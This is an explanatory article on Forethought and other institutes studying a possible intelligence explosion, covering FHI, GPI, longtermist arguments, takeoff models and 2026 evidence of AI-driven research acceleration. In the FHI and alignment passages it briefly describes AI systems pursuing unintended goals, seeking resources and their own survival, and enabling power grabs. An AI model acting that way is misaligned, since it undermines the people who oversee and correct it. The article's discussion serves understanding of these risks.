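# Forethought and other institutes founded since 2024 to study the intelligence explosion

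## What the intelligence explosion is and which institutes study it

Several small research groups, most of them formed since 2024, study what people should do now if AI soon automates AI research. Their work is based on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that progress becomes much faster than human researchers could make it. The idea dates to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, as DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. For decades it was a topic for philosophers and a few computer scientists. The newer groups plan on the assumption that an intelligence explosion could happen within years.

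Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, is the clearest example of such an institute. It studies how people should "navigate explosive AI progress". Its researchers ask which new technologies and challenges AI could bring, and which would come first. They also ask what companies and governments can do to avoid extreme concentrations of power, which beneficial uses of AI to promote, and how to reach a really good future, since a world can avoid catastrophe and still turn out mediocre.

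In March 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought gave a reason to work on the shared question now instead of waiting for better AI and asking it what to do. They argued that an intelligence explosion could squeeze a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and could not always hand them over to future AI systems.

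### How the loop works

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading AI model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code and overseeing the training, while research is deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The loop begins when AI systems take on some of either kind of work.

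A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model gives a concrete picture. Its staff hand Claude some code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold, where a skilled human would need four to eight hours to get to fourfold. Suppose a laboratory gets even a small fraction of that gain on its real training code. Then:

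1. AI does research. Here it finds a faster way to train models.
2. The research improves AI. The laboratory can run more experiments on the chips it already owns, some of them turn up better training methods, and the next model is more capable.
3. The better AI does more research. The new model finds savings that the old one missed and takes over tasks that the old one could not do, and the process returns to the first step.

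These steps don't guarantee an explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, describes the loop as a chain in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He separates labour from total effort because AI research also needs chips to run experiments, and extra automated researchers achieve little if they are all waiting for the same chips. The other links can also be weak, since a model may do better on general tests without becoming a much better researcher, and later discoveries may take more effort than earlier ones. Progress accelerates until something runs out if each turn of the loop yields more than the last, but speeds up only temporarily if each turn yields less.

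A person can expect the full automation of AI research and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. In November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the pace of work at Anthropic, Davidson began to expect full automation considerably sooner. He became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

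### How capable AI is at the end of 2026

According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and were getting harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

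There is also direct evidence that the loop has started. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even the low end is compatible with AI helping to build AI, but a single doubling of pace is far from an explosion and does not show whether another will follow.

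### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

The term "intelligence explosion" describes how fast AI improves, though writers often use it interchangeably with three related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across a wide range of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Both terms describe how able a system is. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same.

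An intelligence explosion is distinct from AGI, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. An explosion might begin before anyone had AGI if an AI system were superb at AI research but poor at law or medicine. A company could also build AGI and find that progress stayed fairly steady, because every new idea had to wait months for a training run. Recursive self-improvement could be slow for the same reason, with each AI-designed successor only slightly better than its predecessor. An explosion would produce superintelligence if it went on long enough, but people might also reach superintelligence gradually, over decades of ordinary research.

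Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. By that definition, its staff write, "we are not there yet". In one experiment, they gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic's staff still describe choosing which problems matter as a human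 advantage.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute that works between technologists and governments, uses a looser definition. It treats recursive self-improvement as something that will build up through many compounding gains, both in the models and in the tools and software around them. By that definition, self-improvement is already under way. People may therefore disagree about whether AI is "self-improving" in 2026 while agreeing on every fact about what the systems do.

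### Macrostrategy, longtermism, existential risk and alignment

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from philosophy, particularly from Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry defines macrostrategy as the study of how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future. A town's street plan can survive for centuries while its houses are replaced, so the person who lays out the streets has more influence on the later town than anyone who builds a house there. Macrostrategy researchers look for decisions with similarly lasting effects.

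Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Engineers who spend extra on a waste store that will stay sealed for thousands of years are protecting people who will live long after them, and most of the public would approve. Longtermists think such concern should carry great weight in decisions generally, because so many people may live in the future.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The permanence of the harm distinguishes it from other disasters, so a worldwide dictatorship that never ended would qualify even if nobody died when it began.

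Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. If a manager pays call-centre staff for each call they close, the staff may hang up on difficult customers to earn the bonus, even though the manager wanted those customers helped. Developers of a misaligned AI system face a similar problem, which is harder to solve if the system is more capable than the people checking it. Forethought's researchers stress that solving alignment would leave other dangers, since perfectly obedient AI systems could help a small group seize power.

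People can worry about an intelligence explosion without being longtermists. An explosion within the next decade would affect people who are already alive, and concern for their jobs, safety and political rights is reason enough to prepare. Longtermism is more useful for explaining what the various groups chose to work on first. It shaped Bostrom's research and Forethought's, while the newer teams at companies and policy institutes argue mostly in terms of security and freedom.

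### The institutes

Six groups make up most of the field. Some are independent nonprofits, two are part of the companies that build the most capable models, and one is a programme at a larger policy institute.

| Group | Start | Founder or head | Legal form | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Mid-2024; public launch March 2025 | Max Dalton, director; co-founded with William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar | Non-profit company, Oxford | How to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI |
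| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director | US 501(c)(3) nonprofit | What the arrival of AGI could look like, and how to prepare for it |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Company since August 2023; Bostrom's post from 2024 | Nick Bostrom, founder and director of research | UK limited company | How present actions affect the long-term future, including the treatment of digital minds |
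| Anthropic Institute | March 2026 | Jack Clark | Part of Anthropic | What powerful AI will do to society, and who should know and govern if recursive self-improvement begins |
| Strategic Futures | August 2026 | Dean Ball wrote the launch post | Team within OpenAI | How to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency |
| Initiative on recursive self-improvement | August 2026 | Krystal Jackson | Grant-funded programme of the Institute for Security and Technology | Which signs of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause |

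"Founded since 2024" is only roughly accurate for these institutes. According to Companies House, the UK's company registry, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative's sole director took office on 7 August 2023, eight months before the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his position at the Initiative from 2024. Forethought is a new team, but it took over the legal entity of an older foundation with almost the same name. The AI Futures Project began as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, and its first tax return, which the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces, gives 2024 as the year of formation. Most outsiders first heard of it in 2025, through its scenario *AI 2027*.

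At least two of the groups launched in 2026 also grew out of earlier work. Anthropic's announcement says the Anthropic Institute merges and expands three existing research teams, which respectively stress-test models, study how people use AI and track its economic effects. The Institute for Security and Technology's programme extends its staff's existing research on AI risk. The origins of OpenAI's team are harder to trace. Its first public statement is *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post of 20 August that launched the team's blog and carries a notice that the views are the author's alone.

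The field is small in both staff and money. Forethought's *About us* page lists thirteen staff, four of them in management and operations or running strategic projects, and the AI Futures Project lists seven. The AI Futures Project took in about $760,000 in 2024, its first year, and spent about $226,000. The programme that Jackson leads started with a grant of $875,000, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Its partner is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Forethought is funded by private individuals, and the AI Futures Project depends mainly on one fund and one major donor, so losing a single backer could quickly shrink either of them. The company teams depend less on donors and can see unreleased models, but they study a technology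 that their employers sell.

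## Earlier institutes and their agendas, 2005 to 2025

The newer institutes took many of their questions, and some of their founders, from four earlier groups. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research centres at the University of Oxford. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research worked closely with GPI, and the Worldview Investigations team belonged to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. FHI, GPI and the Forethought Foundation closed in 2024 or 2025.

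### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, writes in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it had to seek grants on less relevant topics to pay its bills.

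FHI's method was to look for an important question that no academic field had taken up, show that people could make progress on it, and hand it on once others were interested. Bostrom tried to protect his staff from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told the journalist Tom Ough for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", whereas the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals.

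AI became central almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. The book became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI's researchers developed two ideas that support its warning. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The other, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival, which makes dangerous behaviour likely unless designers prevent it. In 2017 FHI added a programme on AI governance, because developers might use even a technically safe system badly. The programme left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

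FHI researchers also quantified questions that had seemed too speculative to study. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the age of the human species to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes had a high chance of killing everyone in any one century. Sandberg takes their result as strong evidence that most of the danger comes from human activity. FHI called its wider research macrostrategy, and its researchers looked especially for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would require abandoning a plan rather than adjusting it. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

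### Why survival came before speed

Bostrom published the argument that most shaped these priorities in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), two years before FHI opened. He began with what is lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

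But by the same numbers, safety matters more than speed. Suppose humanity has a probability *p* of reaching a future that lasts *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses about *p* × *d* years of that future, while raising the probability by Δ*p* gains Δ*p* × *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so *T* is very large, whereas people today could bring settlement forward by a few decades at most. If *T* is a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would make up for a delay of at least ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first priority.

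The conclusion depends on adding up wellbeing across everyone who might live and giving future lives about as much weight as present ones. Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist regardless. They would still want to prevent extinction, but also want technology to arrive quickly enough to save people alive today from dying of old age, so they would have to trade speed against safety.

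The argument also depends on extinction risk eventually falling. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that if the risk stays high indefinitely, humanity can't expect a very long future. At a constant risk of 10% a century, for example, humanity could expect only about ten more centuries, and surviving one of them would be worth far less than Bostrom's calculation implies.

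### Strong longtermism

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and took up such questions in a more conventional academic way. According to the institute's *History of GPI*, its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, and tried to interest other academics in them. They published in peer-reviewed journals, ran 20 workshops and trained young economists.

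William MacAskill, who worked at GPI, founded the Forethought Foundation in the same year to support this kind of research. It was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based ways of doing good. According to its EA Forum entry, the foundation's main areas in 2022 were longtermism, global catastrophic risk and influence on the long-run future. Posts filed under its name include Luisa Rodriguez's study of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead directly to extinction. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £278,488 for the foundation's work promoting academic research on global priorities.

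The best-known argument from this circle is for strong longtermism, which holds that the far-future effects of what people do now matter more than anything else about their actions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) stated the view as two claims about the most important decisions people now face. First, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Second, any such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They suggest counting everything more than about 100 years away as the far future.

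Greaves and MacAskill answered the objection that the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable long before then. They argued that some effects last because the world can enter a "persistent state", which it is likely to stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest case. Rule by a superintelligent system with fixed goals could be another, since software can copy itself and does not age. If people today can change the chance that the world enters a better or worse persistent state, the effect of their action does not fade.

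They then compared the cost of doing so with the cost of one of the best ways to help people today, insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they multiplied the estimated cut in risk by three estimates of how many people are still to come.

| Use of $100 | Lives gained if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
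| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The last row assumes a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. This gives a one-in-100,000 chance that the money prevents such a catastrophe. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the expected gain is a billion lives, or 100 for every $100 spent.

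AI is the only cause that beats bednets on all three population estimates, but it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they had no hard quantitative evidence and relied on expert judgment. Asteroid detection has far better data, but it beats bednets only if about 10¹⁷ or more people are still to come. That is a thousand times their estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth and never creates conscious software. The strength of the case therefore depends heavily on speculative futures or on rough guesses about AI.

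Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reports that Greaves and MacAskill took the charge of fanaticism particularly seriously. Spending $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe can seem fanatical when the same money would certainly help many people now. One reply is that the alternatives are also unattractive. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three bad features: it recommends risking arbitrarily large gains at arbitrarily long odds, it refuses arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

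Other GPI papers narrowed the argument's scope. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observed that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that democratic governments cannot base their policy on that case, because it would require them to reduce existential risk even if this demanded extreme sacrifices from people now alive. A person can support much more spending to prevent catastrophes without accepting strong longtermism.

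### Whether to act now or save for later

Longtermists still have to decide when to spend. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that "we live during the hinge of history", which suggests spending now. MacAskill doubted Parfit's claim. He defined a time's influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount directly at that time instead of investing it, and asked whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live.

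Two views would support a yes. On the "time of perils" view, people have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it, so extinction risk is high now and will later fall. On the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a future technology will let whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of history. The most likely such technology is AI more capable than people.

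MacAskill's first objection was that the starting odds are very low. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the person were among that million than if they were not. He noted that a well-run randomised trial with a conventionally significant result supplies a factor of about three, while the arguments for perils or lock-in are informal. When someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, it is more reasonable to suspect a bad shuffle than to credit luck, and he thought people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect their own reasoning.

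His second objection is that later generations tend to know more. A rich, educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the long-term future would have done better to leave their money to us, because people at the time lacked modern science and accepted slavery as natural. If knowledge and moral understanding keep growing, our successors will be better placed than we are to improve the long-term future.

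He also gave the best arguments for the other side. Humanity still lives on a single planet, where one group can affect everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, the world would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid progress also makes it more likely that people will soon invent whichever technology determines the future. MacAskill concluded that the peak of influence may well come in the next few millennia, but probably not in our lifetimes.

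In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticised both objections and found important ambiguities in the definition of influence. The argument from starting odds is particularly open to challenge because nobody has to reason as if they were a randomly chosen person. People can see that they live early, on one planet, during very fast growth. MacAskill himself accepted that the small size of present civilisation should shift the odds a good deal.

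If MacAskill was right, altruists should mostly invest. The economist Philip Trammell, also at GPI, developed this idea as patient philanthropy. At a real return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years. If that return exceeds the world economy's growth rate by one percentage point, the investment's share of the economy grows sevenfold over that time. MacAskill also counted recruiting more altruists as a form of investment. He and Greaves suggested that a society could set up a fund that pays out only when it finds a good enough way to help the far future.

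Other donors' behaviour strengthens the case for waiting. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest versions, the patient donors save while the impatient ones fund the cause, then fund it alone once the others' money has run out.

One difficulty is that the people a donor could help today can also invest. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, an EA Forum post from December 2025, describes a hypothetical donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who then invest it at 7% a year. After a century, they and their heirs would have $8.68 trillion. Investment growth alone is therefore no reason to keep the money. The donor must also expect better uses for it later, and that expectation is wrong if the decisive events are only years away. By 2025 MacAskill was at Forethought,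 arguing that people should start preparing for an intelligence explosion immediately.

### Open Philanthropy's models of AI progress

Open Philanthropy's researchers tried to estimate how soon such events might come, which philosophical arguments could not settle. They used explicit models, in which a reader could see and change each assumption. An earlier report, Bio Anchors, modelled when highly capable AI might arrive. Tom Davidson then studied how quickly AI would go from useful to dominant, which researchers call takeoff speed.

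*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. This definition depends on what AI can do, so slow adoption by employers does not lengthen takeoff.

In his model, AI ability rises continuously with two inputs, the computation used in training and the quality of the algorithms. Researchers often multiply the two and call the product effective compute. The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation, and how fast effective compute grows. As a hypothetical example, if full automation needed 1,000 times as much and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last three years, or less if AI sped up the research that produces better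 chips and algorithms.

In 2023 Davidson forecast that takeoff would take about three years and that clearly superhuman AI would arrive within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. People had called this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff" to distinguish it from one in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence in days or weeks. Davidson thought the name was misleading, because progress can be gradual and still too fast for institutions to handle comfortably.

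The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, and Davidson has updated his views as evidence about AI research has come in. Its accuracy depended on its inputs, and in 2023 nobody could measure how much more computation full automation would need. But the explicit model made disagreement more useful, because critics could change a particular number and see how much the forecast changed. The approach also passed directly to the newer institutes. Davidson later co-founded Forethought, and in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* he credits most of the explanation of the framework to Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project.

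### How the institutes closed

FHI had more money than ever after Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg reports that the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. But the faculty had limited capacity to process new hires, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, so much of the grant went unspent. Lead researchers and many junior staff left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

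The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website blames "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg describes "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, and recalls that staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use one small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute.

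Some former staff thought FHI shared the blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him during an investigation, which found in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Ough reports that Oxford has not contradicted this.

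These accounts make it easy to believe that FHI's and the faculty's working methods clashed. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty set out to throttle FHI. That is harder to establish, because almost all the evidence comes from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined to comment.

According to its own history, GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and expected other researchers to continue parts of its work. The history gives no reason for the closure. Ough had cited GPI as an institute comparable to FHI that survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, so GPI did not necessarily repeat FHI's experience.

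Open Philanthropy continues under a new name, Coefficient Giving. The Forethought Foundation shut down in 2024, and Forethought took over its legal entity.

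## The founding of Forethought and what it changed, 2024 to early 2025

Forethought grew out of a research plan that William MacAskill published in early 2024, while FHI was still open. The plan already contained the core of the argument that he and Fin Moorhouse made a year later about hard-to-reverse decisions, which he called Grand Challenges. He thought people would face these decisions even if AI systems did what their developers intended. For example, they would have to decide what rights to give digital beings and who should control an automated military.

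MacAskill most wanted to study how people could deliberate well through such a period, because better deliberation would help with every challenge. It might also make AI safer, because if competitors could trust whoever built superintelligence first to share power, they would have less reason to race and cut corners on safety. He gave himself six months to explore the subject, which he thought might lead to books, policy papers or research institutes.

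In January 2024 Lukas Finnveden, who had written reports for Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, published lists of projects that would be especially valuable if AI transformed the world within ten years. Finnveden (2024) explained in *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* that most of these projects would be worth doing even if AI were guaranteed to be aligned. Forethought now hosts the series on its website.

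### From seminars to an institute

Forethought started with "a plethora of Google docs", according to its launch announcement. The founders then ran a series of seminars, which by mid-2024 had turned into an organisation with four cofounders. Max Dalton, the director, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism and had earlier worked as a researcher at FHI, according to The Org's *Max Dalton* profile. MacAskill gave up his associate professorship at Oxford in 2024. Tom Davidson came from the Worldview Investigations team, where he had built his model of takeoff speeds. Amrit Sidhu-Brar took charge of operations.

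The founders took over the old Forethought Foundation's legal entity, which let them start quickly. Apart from MacAskill's involvement in both organisations, the continuity was mainly administrative. The founders apologised for the confusion over the shared name, joking that they had considered "like 500 names" without finding one they liked better.

Forethought worked for months before its public launch. In October 2024, Lizka Vaintrob (2024) wrote in *Announcing my departure from CEA* that she had joined as a research fellow to study how people should prepare for explosive growth. The group launched publicly in March 2025, on the same day it published its main paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Two wealthy donors had given enough to fund the team at its existing size until about March 2026. The founders wanted another $1–2 million to hire more researchers, rely on more than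 two donors and plan two years ahead.

### What the founders believed

At launch, the founders' "modal" timelines had AI research becoming mostly automated within two to eight years, or between early 2027 and early 2033. A mode is the most likely value, so this view is compatible with a substantial chance that automation comes much later. The founders gave no probabilities. They also did not predict an intelligence explosion, and said only that AGI "might significantly accelerate technological progress".

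Forethought planned to study the future from two perspectives. The first, preparing for the intelligence explosion, meant starting from what AI may make possible and working out which challenges would follow, including new weapons of mass destruction and new routes to dictatorship. The second was achieving a near-best future, one with most of the value that people could have achieved. This meant starting from an outcome people would be glad to reach and working backwards to the ways they could miss it.

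The second perspective departs further from Bostrom, who had put reducing existential risk first. Forethought's founders agreed that avoiding catastrophe matters, but thought that achieving a near-best future "might be even more important". They did not claim to know what such a future would look like. They hoped to describe a "viatopia", a state of the world very likely to lead to a very good future, so that people could aim for it without first agreeing on what that future should be. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit he had cofounded, that although he was a moral philosopher he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would be like.

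The founders were not confident that these were the best ways to divide the subject and invited researchers with other agendas to join them.

### Four working principles

The founders' first principle was to stay small. They meant to grow slowly and hire from the few people with the best records on hard questions about AI's future. By autumn 2025 they had six researchers. The 2026 budget in Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) allowed for about 13 full-time staff, or 16 with extra money. That is fast growth, but it would still leave the group well under half the size of FHI at its peak.

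They also chose to "communicate to the nerds", meaning specialists in think tanks, companies and government who already think about AI, rather than policymakers themselves. Forethought has since loosened this rule and now also counts policymakers and the general public among its readers. Its *Careers* page describes its work as "researching what to do and encouraging people to act", and Stefan Torges, its head of strategic initiatives, develops policy proposals and looks for people to carry them out.

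Another principle was openness to "weird" ideas. The founders wanted to judge ideas by their plausibility and importance, even those outside the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable in mainstream politics. They reasoned that very fast progress would turn many science-fiction questions into practical ones. However, researchers can rarely test such ideas. One research fellow, six weeks into the job, wrote that the work sometimes felt like "just writing in Google Docs with unclear prospects of getting anywhere".

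That comment appeared under a post by Lizka Vaintrob, *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, where staff discussed the workplace unusually frankly. Much of the discussion was about the last principle, intellectual autonomy. Forethought lets its researchers, especially senior ones, choose their own topics and publish freely, and the founders promised no "party line". MacAskill listed subjects the team disagreed on, including the risk of an AI takeover, whether to pause AI development and whether the near-best-future perspective was mistaken altogether.

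Other staff thought the range of views was too narrow. The new research fellow worried that Forethought was "a bit of an echo chamber". Vaintrob thought most of its work relied on the assumptions of a small circle of AI safety researchers. A colleague agreed that most of the team held similar views, but thought they had largely reached them independently. Staff also disagreed about whom to hire. One expected that recruiting supporters of "AI as normal technology", who think AI's effects will depend on how people gradually deploy it, would be frustrating and unproductive. Another had a shortlist that included someone who did not believe in an intelligence explosion.

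The critics have a point, because researchers who are free to choose their topics still seldom question the premises they share, and a small group hired for their record in one field tends to share many. This is a particular weakness for an institute meant to notice what others have missed.

### How the agenda differs from the older ones

The founders named FHI and the Worldview Investigations team as models. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project calls Forethought "a spiritual successor" to both in a testimonial on Forethought's *Donate* page. GPI is less closely related, although MacAskill cofounded it. The table compares Forethought at its launch with the two university institutes.

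| | FHI | GPI | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | From the present to billions of years ahead | Mainly the far future, more than about a century away | The next decade or so, because of its possible long-term effects |
| Main question | What could destroy humanity's long-term potential, and what else has everyone overlooked? | How can people do the most good? | How can people navigate the transition to superintelligent AI? |
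| Disciplines | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics | Philosophy, economics, psychology | Mainly philosophy, economic modelling and generalist research, with some computer science and history |
| Home | University of Oxford | University of Oxford | Independent nonprofit in Oxford |
| Audience | Researchers and, through books, the wider public | Other academics | AI specialists in think tanks, companies and government |
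| Form of publication | Papers, reports and books | Peer-reviewed journals | Its own website, preprints and podcast |
| View of alignment | A central problem, joined by AI governance in 2017 | One way among several to improve the far future | Important, but other problems are more neglected |

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Forethought both tried to free their researchers from what the *FHI Final Report* calls "ordinary academic pressures", and Forethought removed them altogether by leaving the university. It also gave up some useful checks. Journal referees are slow and often dislike speculative work, but they are outsiders who have to be persuaded. Forethought relies more on comments from colleagues and people who already follow the subject.

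Forethought differs most sharply from GPI, whose philosophers and economists asked which general principles should guide people who want to do good. Forethought's questions are tied to one expected event, the intelligence explosion. If AI research is not automated for another fifty years, much of Forethought's work will have come too early, but GPI's arguments about how to value the future would be unaffected.

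### Why the agenda changed

MacAskill gave faster AI progress as his first reason. By 2025 he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon after. He had earlier doubted that people today live at the hinge of history, and he told 80,000 Hours that this large shift came from a change in how he made forecasts. He had previously relied on the "outside view", in which forecasters assume that any particular period is unlikely to be special and that long-run trends will continue. Forecasters taking the "inside view" examine what is driving events. In early 2020, for example, people who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, although nothing in the preceding decades suggested it.

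MacAskill had informally compared the two methods since 2017 and thought the inside view had done better on the pandemic, solar power and AI. He also argued, more specifically, that investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually rapid progress.

His comparison is weak evidence, because he chose the cases himself, from memory. He said he wished he had done it more formally, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, did not share many of his views. The argument from investment is stronger, and AI's progress since then has been fast enough to support his change of mind. But faster progress explains only why he turned to AI, not why he chose problems other than alignment, which also becomes more urgent as AI improves.

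He gave another argument for that in his 2024 plan. He wrote that governing explosive growth was about as important as alignment, "not dramatically less tractable" and much more neglected, so an extra researcher would probably achieve more there. If a thousand people study one problem and fifty study another that is equally important and equally hard, the fifty will have left many of the best questions untouched, so the next person should usually join them.

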